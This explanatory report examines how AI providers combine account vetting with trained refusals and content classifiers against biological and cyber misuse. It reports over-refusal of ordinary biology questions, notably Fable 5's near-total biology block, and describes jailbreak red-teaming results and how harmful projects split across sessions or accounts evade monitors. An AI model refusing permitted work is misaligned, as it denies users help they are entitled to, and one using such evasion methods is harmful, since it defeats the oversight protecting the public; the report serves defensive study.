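# Account-level and model-level safeguards for dangerous AI capabilities

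## The two layers and how a request passes through them

Companies that sell access to advanced AI models try to stop customers from using them to build biological weapons or break into computer systems. They can use safeguards at two levels, the account and the model. Account-level safeguards are based on who the customer is and what the account has done. The company can check who is signing up, watch what the account does, write limits into the contract and ban people who break them. Model-level safeguards are based on the content of a request or answer. One is a trained refusal, which is a model's learned habit of declining certain requests. The other is a content classifier, a smaller AI system that runs beside the model, reads requests and answers, and blocks those it scores as dangerous.

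OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use both layers. They have published enough detail to trace how a request is handled, from the user's sign-up to their ban.

### What counts as a dangerous capability

The working definitions of dangerous capabilities come from the companies. Under OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model gets a "High" biological rating if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It gets a "Critical" cyber rating if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI gave its new model both ratings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

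The cyber evidence is fairly direct. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used, hardened browser, ordinary research tools and an objective, but no hints. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a build that the experts later found lacked some production defences. After another 12 hours it had an attack that worked on the official release. The biological evidence is less direct. Astra scored 56% on 322 troubleshooting questions in virology, compared with an average of 22% for 36 human virologists, but it scored below the expert level on a different test of laboratory protocols. Exam scores are also limited evidence of success in a laboratory, and OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution that laboratory studies might still overturn.

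Both capabilities are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Defenders have to find flaws to patch them. In medicine, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

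Companies have considerable freedom to decide which dangers go on the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies. The policies concentrate on predefined categories, such as cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe", without measurable criteria.

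### One request, step by step

A vaccine laboratory or someone trying to make a weapon might ask a model for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI lists this sort of troubleshooting among the dual-use work it restricts.

The provider often learns little at sign-up. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a thorough check, with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, plus a legal name, address and registration number if the customer is an organisation. But the company is introducing it only for "a few use cases". *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI asks for ID "occasionally". So the provider may well not have verified the sender's identity. Even where it has, it doesn't know what the person wants with the virus, or whether the same person will be using the account next month. Some of the misuse that prompted Anthropic's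 *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* involved credentials stolen from business customers.

Next comes the access tier, which determines which version of the model the account can use. Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards around it, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A verified vaccine laboratory might qualify for a trusted access programme, which gives vetted customers a more capable or less restricted model. OpenAI can also restrict an account further. It trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it judges to be higher risk. In cybersecurity, that setting rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard one allows. The account layer therefore affects the model layer, because the answer a person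 gets depends partly on the provider's judgement of the account, and the provider has almost nothing to base that judgement on when the account is new.

An input classifier then reads the text of the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so words the user never typed can cause a block. Virology is on Fable's restricted list, so the virus question would probably trigger a fallback. In a fallback, the system sends the blocked request to a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 5, and labels the answer accordingly. Software developers who connect to the model directly have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks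 on the classifier. The classifier has the full text but no evidence about the laboratory, the funding or where the samples will be stored.

If the request gets through, the model itself may still refuse. Developers train models to refuse using examples of declined requests, rewards for answers that human raters prefer, and practice against prompts built to deceive the model. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes these methods. A prompting method that defeats the safeguards is called a jailbreak. The model can draw on the whole conversation and its knowledge of virology, so it can often tell a routine question from an alarming one. But if the sender claims to run a vaccine laboratory, the model usually cannot verify the claim.

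An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, which helps because a vague question can draw a very specific reply. OpenAI first scans conversations with a fast classifier that flags anything about biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which track patterns in the model's internal computations. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. These safeguards examine only the current conversation, so they can miss a harmful project that a user spreads over several sessions, accounts and products, with each piece permissible on its own.

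For that reason providers keep a log. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, on the grounds that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. The rule was aimed at business customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to accept. Anthropic has since designed an arrangement in which the logs can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls and automated flags go to the customer's own staff. Eligible customers keep zero data retention until it is ready. A log records the sequence of requests, which is missing from each classifier call, but it covers only one provider. It can also mislead about who is asking, because a reseller relay, a service that passes many hidden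 customers' requests through accounts it controls, can make those customers look like one busy client.

Later review uses that record. Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations by default, but an automated flag can open them to a small group of approved reviewers, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. A reviewer can read the virus question alongside everything else the account has asked, which is more context than any earlier step provides. The base rate, the share of all customers or requests that are malicious, is presumably tiny, so even an accurate detector will produce many false positives (harmless customers or requests that a safeguard flags or blocks). Precision, the share of flagged cases that are malicious, can then be low even when the detector misses very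 few malicious cases.

The last step is a decision about the account. OpenAI lists extra monitoring, a stricter blocking setting, a prompt to apply for trusted access, loss of the most advanced biological or cyber capabilities, suspension and a ban. A provider can also report a user to the authorities, though OpenAI's list does not include this. A business that passes on requests from many users can attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the others. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". Anthropic allows appeals, so someone who loses an account over legitimate vaccine work can contest the decision. A banned user with harmful intentions may try to return under another name.

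### Why classifiers and refusals form one layer

The classifiers and the model's refusal training apply the same test to a professor of virology and a stranger who send the same words under the same settings. This report treats these safeguards as one layer because they all judge content. Activation classifiers fit that description slightly less well because they examine the model's internal activations, but they still predict the content of an answer. The Frontier Model Forum instead reserves "model-level" for changes to the model's parameters and counts classifiers as "system-level".

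A model's refusals come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier is separate, so the provider can replace it without changing the model. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for Fable 5, which it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, then generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

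The difference matters even more once a model leaves the provider's servers. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that controls outside the model can still work after this, provided that people still reach the model through a platform that applies them.

OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers in the hope that the two will not fail together. That should help against a trick that exploits a quirk of one system. It helps much less when the request looks innocent, because both systems receive the same innocent wording.

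### How banks vet and watch their customers

The account layer resembles an older system in banking. Anti-money-laundering rules make banks responsible for noticing when customers move criminal money. The rules start with customer due diligence (CDD), which requires the bank to identify the customer, learn the purpose of the account and keep monitoring it. "Know your customer" (KYC) is the everyday name for the identity part. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls it, because a shell company, which has no real business, can hide that person. The information Anthropic requests from an organisation does not include the names of its owners.

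The bank then monitors the customer's payments. Software flags payments that differ from what the bank would expect from such a customer, and staff look into the alerts. If they suspect crime, the bank must send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR), generally without telling the customer.

The system depends on penalties. Regulators can fine a bank for weak controls without showing that it meant to help a criminal. The threat of fines also encourages de-risking, in which a bank drops whole groups of customers to avoid the cost or risk of vetting them. AI companies face milder pressure. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own published safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what would count as a violation.

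### Where the idea of vetting AI users came from

Early debate about dangerous models was mostly about which code and weights a laboratory should release. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers let people use a model through a cloud service without giving them a copy. OpenAI already did this with GPT-3, an early language model open only to approved users. Shevlane separated "software-level" controls, built into the AI system, from "procedural" ones, built into the way people get access to it. To prevent a model from being used for medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software-level control, or vet users and reject those who want it for that purpose, which is a procedural one.

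A year later, Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, similarly distinguished between restrictions on usage, such as filters, and restrictions on users. To restrict users, they suggested that AI developers run KYC checks, including comparing users against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, and remove access for people who appear to misuse a model. They worried that such measures might reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They had some reason to worry, since the filters on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

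*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) draws directly on banking to propose that the US government require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk clients. Few customers would cross that threshold, and the proposal does not cover everyday use of finished models. Ansari argues that the same duties could in principle apply to providers of finished models, though the work would be very different because these providers handle a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by software, while the cloud companies have a handful of large clients with long jobs.

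OpenAI and Anthropic now apply versions of both controls, vetting people and filtering text, to the same request. How each layer fails is now a harder and more important question than which one to choose.

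## Trained refusals and content classifiers: how they work and how often they err

A model-level safeguard can mistakenly let a dangerous answer through or block a harmless question. Adjusting it to reduce one kind of mistake usually causes more of the other, and how much more depends largely on how the safeguard was built.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. At that stage, it will try to continue a dangerous request just as it would a recipe. Developers later train it to refuse such requests.

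To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, developers usually start with examples. Staff, contractors or another AI model write requests and pair each one with a good reply, which for a dangerous request is a refusal. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make similar replies more likely. The examples should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, paired with proper answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request that contains an alarming word.

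Next comes preference training, in which the model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate system that scores answers. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's is two points higher, it is about 88%. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly. If the raters penalize dangerous help much more than needless refusals, the model will tend to become over-cautious.

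A developer can replace some of the raters' work by writing down what the model should refuse and having an AI model judge answers against those rules. OpenAI's method, Deliberative Alignment, also teaches the model the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists Deliberative Alignment among the measures behind recent progress in safeguards.

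This training makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't give the model a fixed list of banned requests. The model can therefore refuse to answer a question on one try and answer it on the next.

### How developers build a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters, starting with a constitution that lists barred and allowed content. For chemical weapons, the barred list included help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while the allowed list included explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential because it keeps the classifier from blocking everything near the subject.

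The team then needed far more examples than people could write by hand, so it had a model without refusal training write requests in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The team translated and paraphrased the examples, added known jailbreaks and used a model to invent new ones, so that the classifier would train on the same content in many forms. It also trained the classifier on harmless conversations collected from contractors, as examples of ordinary use.

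The team used this data to train two classifiers. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as it appears, estimating after each token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, every token in an answer carries the label of the finished answer, so the classifier learns to detect harmful answers early. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. Early detection matters because the system cannot retract words already on the user's screen.

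To change what the classifier blocks, the provider edits the constitution and repeats the process, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology filter.

### The safety margin

A classifier's blocking threshold sets the tradeoff between missing dangerous requests and blocking harmless ones. If the classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for danger, a threshold of 0.9 would block only the plainly dangerous requests and miss many of the disguised ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch more of the disguised requests but also block many harmless ones. Better training can reduce the overlap between the scores of dangerous and harmless requests, but as long as some overlap remains, any threshold will get some requests wrong.

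Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. The company made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches the few requests in it that are dangerous. It also makes jailbreaks less harmful, because someone who gets just past the classifier reaches only the probably harmless material in the margin.

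Anthropic calls that a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak draws out one specific dangerous behaviour, which limits its use to an attacker, while a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon involves many steps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need detailed help with most of those steps, and that the help would have to be reliable because a novice can't check the answers.

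Within days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded with export controls that took the model off the market until July. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same flaws, although they are weaker than Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Although Anthropic was judging its own product, this is decent evidence that the jailbreak was minor.

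Although the reported jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, the company trained a new classifier to block it. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The trouble arose partly because companies and governments had no shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much human effort an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the technique. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first of these.

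### How hard the classifiers are to break

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from red teaming, in which a company has people attack its system and report what they find. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some people extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

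The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. These results suggest that trained refusals alone gave little protection against a determined attacker, at least in a model of that generation. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the over-cautious prototype, while the small rise in refusals was measured on the later version. The work therefore didn't show that a single system could both withstand that much human attack and rarely refuse harmless requests.

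A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that further red teaming had broken the original design. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, taking an average of 27 hours for each. The team tried several replacements. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the question. A "cascade" uses less compute by running a small classifier on everything and passing only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations and needs almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

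The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak is an attack that got answers to all eight.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
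| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None by paid testers | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

The final system looks best on security, but the vulnerability counts are small. At the original design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The results also depend on the testers' skill. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

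Most of the drop in refusals also came from something other than the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% the year before, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the final system's computing overhead is 3.5% of the old design's.

Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 while it took a graduate-level science exam. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. These drops are somewhat reassuring, but the difference between them suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that impair the model less.

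The UK AI Security Institute has tested systems from several companies and found a universal jailbreak in every one. The jailbroken systems gave answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. However, jailbreaks now take more effort. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with an already public technique, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

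The hours experts spend breaking a system measure how hard it is to find an attack. Copying a known attack can be much easier, as the 10-minute case shows. A system that takes seven hours to break therefore stays protected only if the developer finds and fixes the weakness before others learn of the attack.

Protection also varies by subject. Biology is one of the best-defended, and the institute has often found it much easier to jailbreak a model for other kinds of harmful request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one of its researchers said it took about five hours to break one model on biology and credited the gains to companies' investment in safeguards. More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance.

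The institute's newest cybersecurity result is no better. In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

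*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model into reliably helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A better-funded attacker might still succeed against those two, but the best safeguards are clearly much harder to break than the weakest.

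### What models refuse when someone simply asks

Most people never attempt a jailbreak, so it also matters how models respond to plain questions. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured this for biology in *BioTIER* (2026). Fifteen SecureBio specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions. A model should refuse 398 of these when they come from the general public. The other 144 are harmless, though many touch on sensitive subjects. The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times, and a jury of three other models judged whether each reply contained the requested information. The jury didn't check whether the information was correct or would be useful to an attacker.

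Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, refused only 41%. Even the four highest-scoring models answered up to 83% of the questions on one dangerous theme, which the researchers have not disclosed, and most of the 52 models answered all of them.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most dangerous questions, also answered the fewest harmless ones, at 76%. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only slightly fewer dangerous questions (95%) but answered at least 86% of the harmless ones. The needless refusals clustered around sensitive topics. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes them as errors of judgement at the edge of what is risky, which a clearer boundary could reduce.

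These scores can go out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no change in its answers to harmless ones. Almost all of its refusals in the second run came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in the first. GPT-5.5's refusals of dangerous questions had fallen from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%, while Opus 4.8's held steady. Customers would have had no easy way to notice these changes, since the models' names had stayed the same.

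BioTIER covers only direct requests, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a model resists jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had already improved when FAR.AI reported that the model could be jailbroken for under $300. Some newer models also still trail the leaders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives its model a refusal score of 64.6% on the 398 dangerous questions, though that ranked second among the 13 models in that comparison.

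The BioTIER researchers think a model should refuse 149 of their 398 questions when a member of the public asks but answer them for a verified scientist. A classifier that sees only the text cannot do both, because it cannot verify who is asking.

### The over-blocking of biology on Fable 5

Anthropic ran into this problem on a large scale with Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic chose to block this broadly, and the technology did not require it. Six months earlier, the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flagged one request in 2,000, but they targeted content related to weapons. Fable 5 was a far more capable model, and its classifier covered nearly all of biology.

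Users noticed the over-blocking at once. It became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, which quotes one observer's complaint that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users' harmless sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

The most detailed criticism came in June from an anonymous biologist's guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist complained that the safeguards stopped people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and warned that governments might make such restrictions compulsory for every new model. The biologist argued that all technology is dual use, so a company that wants special restrictions has to show that its product is unusually dangerous. Anthropic had based its case on tests that outsiders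 could not inspect. One was a multiple-choice virology exam, and the biologist doubted that exam results were much help in judging the risk of an attack.

The biologist also examined BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available to outsiders, and reported several errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, when the genes belonged to a mouse. The biologist argued that if the visible work was this careless, nobody should take the hidden work on trust. The errors are a reasonable ground for suspicion, but they are weak evidence about the hidden tests. The biologist had spent only about an hour finding the first problems and conceded that some of the criticisms might be wrong.

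A further objection was that biology depends on slow experiments, so a clever model can't simply reason its way to a new drug or a new weapon. The evidence is mixed. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. The trial found no significant overall benefit from the AI, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that it could easily have missed one. There were also signs of a benefit on some steps. The UK AI Security Institute studied an earlier stage, planning a virology experiment, and found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with people who had only the internet. The two studies suggest that AI helps a novice more with planning than with bench work. Both used models older than Fable 5, so we can't tell from them how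 dangerous it is.

When Anthropic loosened the filter in August, it explained why the filter had been so broad. It said that Fable 5 could beat experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that its own assessments showed the model could give a malicious person capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and argued that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic had expected the false positives and accepted them because a single case of misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The broad filter also let everyone else start using Fable 5, which Anthropic said it would otherwise have held back for weeks or months while it improved the filter.

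This is a good answer to the complaint about inconvenience if the danger is real. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about evidence, because the claim of danger still rests mainly on assessments the public cannot check.

The August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, which dealt with much of the problem with everyday questions. The new rules describe harmless uses in much more detail, and Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. The change mainly helps people who want to understand a symptom, interpret a lab result or study biology, and doctors and nurses get more help with clinical work. Anthropic hasn't said how many fallbacks there were before the change, so we don't know how many harmless questions it still blocks.

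Professional biologists gained much less because virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development, and it plans to serve those users through trusted access programmes. Rewriting the rules had helped where harmless questions look different from dangerous ones, but in virology they often look the same.

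### The pause on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei, 2026). The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic separately delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said this delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

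In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude filter, which spared most users a wait of weeks or months. The pause reverses that choice, since Anthropic decided in November to hold its next models until the filter was ready.

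## Why the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose

A vaccine researcher and someone in a weapons programme can send a model the same question about a failed virus experiment. A classifier that reads only the text will give both requests the same score, so no threshold can block one and allow the other.

For any given text, let q be the share of its senders who mean harm. From the text alone, even a perfect classifier could only determine q, not which senders are malicious. If q is 1 in 10,000, blocking the text turns away 9,999 other people for every malicious one it stops. Better training brings the classifier's estimate closer to q, but it doesn't change q. Telling the malicious senders from the others takes more information, such as the rest of the conversation or facts about the sender.

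When a harmful request and a harmless one have identical text, a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. Real requests often contain clues to their purpose that a good classifier can use, but people with something to hide have a reason to leave those clues out.

### The same words from different people

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that in biology, open malice is often a sign of an amateur, because skilled attackers can pass their work off as ordinary research. All five of its biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

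Sometimes even the person making a request doesn't know its purpose. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Vetting could also miss such cases, since an honest scientist in such a programme could pass an interview.

Cybersecurity has the same problem. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to collect files of credentials from cloud storage and delete the logs. Three leading models refused the version with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other. Since the requested actions were identical, the models were in effect refusing because the user had admitted malicious intent.

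*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) discusses AI tools that design proteins. Screening software compares new designs with known pathogens, so it can miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be harmful. Better science might solve these problems, but it would not help with the paper's example of two users who generate sequences resembling influenza proteins. One is developing a vaccine, while the other claims to study mitochondrial genomes. The sequences look equally suspicious, and only the declared purposes give a reviewer grounds to treat the users differently.

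### Harmful projects made of harmless pieces

A project can be harmful even if almost every request in it is ordinary. Anthropic's report describes a user in Russia who said they were a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and who used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The goods included German-made magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude looked up suppliers, drafted requests for quotes in three languages, wrote tender documents and helped merge spreadsheets. Anthropic judged that the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry, and banned the account. It said such activity is hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane".

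Procurement already consists of small office tasks, so the user did not need a scheme to split up the work. Most of the individual requests contained no evidence of their purpose. But the user also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anyone who read those briefings alongside the requests for quotes would have had little doubt about the purpose.

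Researchers had already studied deliberate versions of this problem. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues argued that refusals cannot ensure safety, because some malicious tasks are combinations of harmless ones. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refused malicious requests with a weaker one that often didn't. One set of 300 tasks called for working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. Together they reached 43%, although Opus did only harmless work. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, which was more capable than Llama on these tasks and went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus. GPT-4 did the grading and another model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates deserve some caution, but grading errors cannot explain a jump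 from 3% to 43%.

One weakness of earlier tests was that weak models could often do the harmful tasks unaided, or strong models didn't refuse them. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without such refusals could answer. Only 50 of 4,800 candidate biology questions met these criteria. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly and at most 19% with jailbreaks, but splitting the questions raised the score to between 45% and 51%. Because the questions were multiple-choice, a fairer baseline for splitting is the weak model's score on its own, which was close to random guessing. Splitting also gained little against models that seldom refused, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which already scored 78% when asked directly.

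The pieces were hard to detect. Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, an openly available classifier, scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on jailbreaks. The test was demanding because the harmless prompts were also pieces of sensitive biology questions, but a biology filter has to distinguish between such prompts. Judging each user's most suspicious prompts together raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.86. False positives still rose sharply when harmful prompts were only a small part of a user's traffic.

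Detection is easier when an AI agent carries out the whole project in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. The monitors that judged the agent's actions, rather than the words people sent it, reached a high AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. This shows that a request that is ambiguous on its own can become clear once a monitor has the rest of the project.

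Timing was a bigger problem, as none of the monitors was good at giving its first warning at a useful point on split tasks. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as useful only if it came after the agent first committed to a harmful action and before it completed the harmful goal. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email and sends out the stolen data at message 68. A warning at message 71 would correctly identify the attack but come too late to stop it.

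### Pieces spread over sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time loses this advantage when the project is spread over several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the 2025 benchmark, tested this in cybersecurity. A weaker model coordinated GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts, and no agent was given the full task. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself, but the team of agents solved 37% to 40%. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that was split up within a single conversation, but only 20% of those spread across accounts.

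The researchers then built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks while blocking 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% while blocking 2.7%. At 100 to one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard one 55%, and each blocked about 1.5% of the harmless conversations. The standard monitor did much better here than before, so its earlier catch rate of 20% clearly depends on the test. This test counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests. In real traffic, harmless conversations presumably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one, and the researchers say their monitor "does not solve" distributed misuse.

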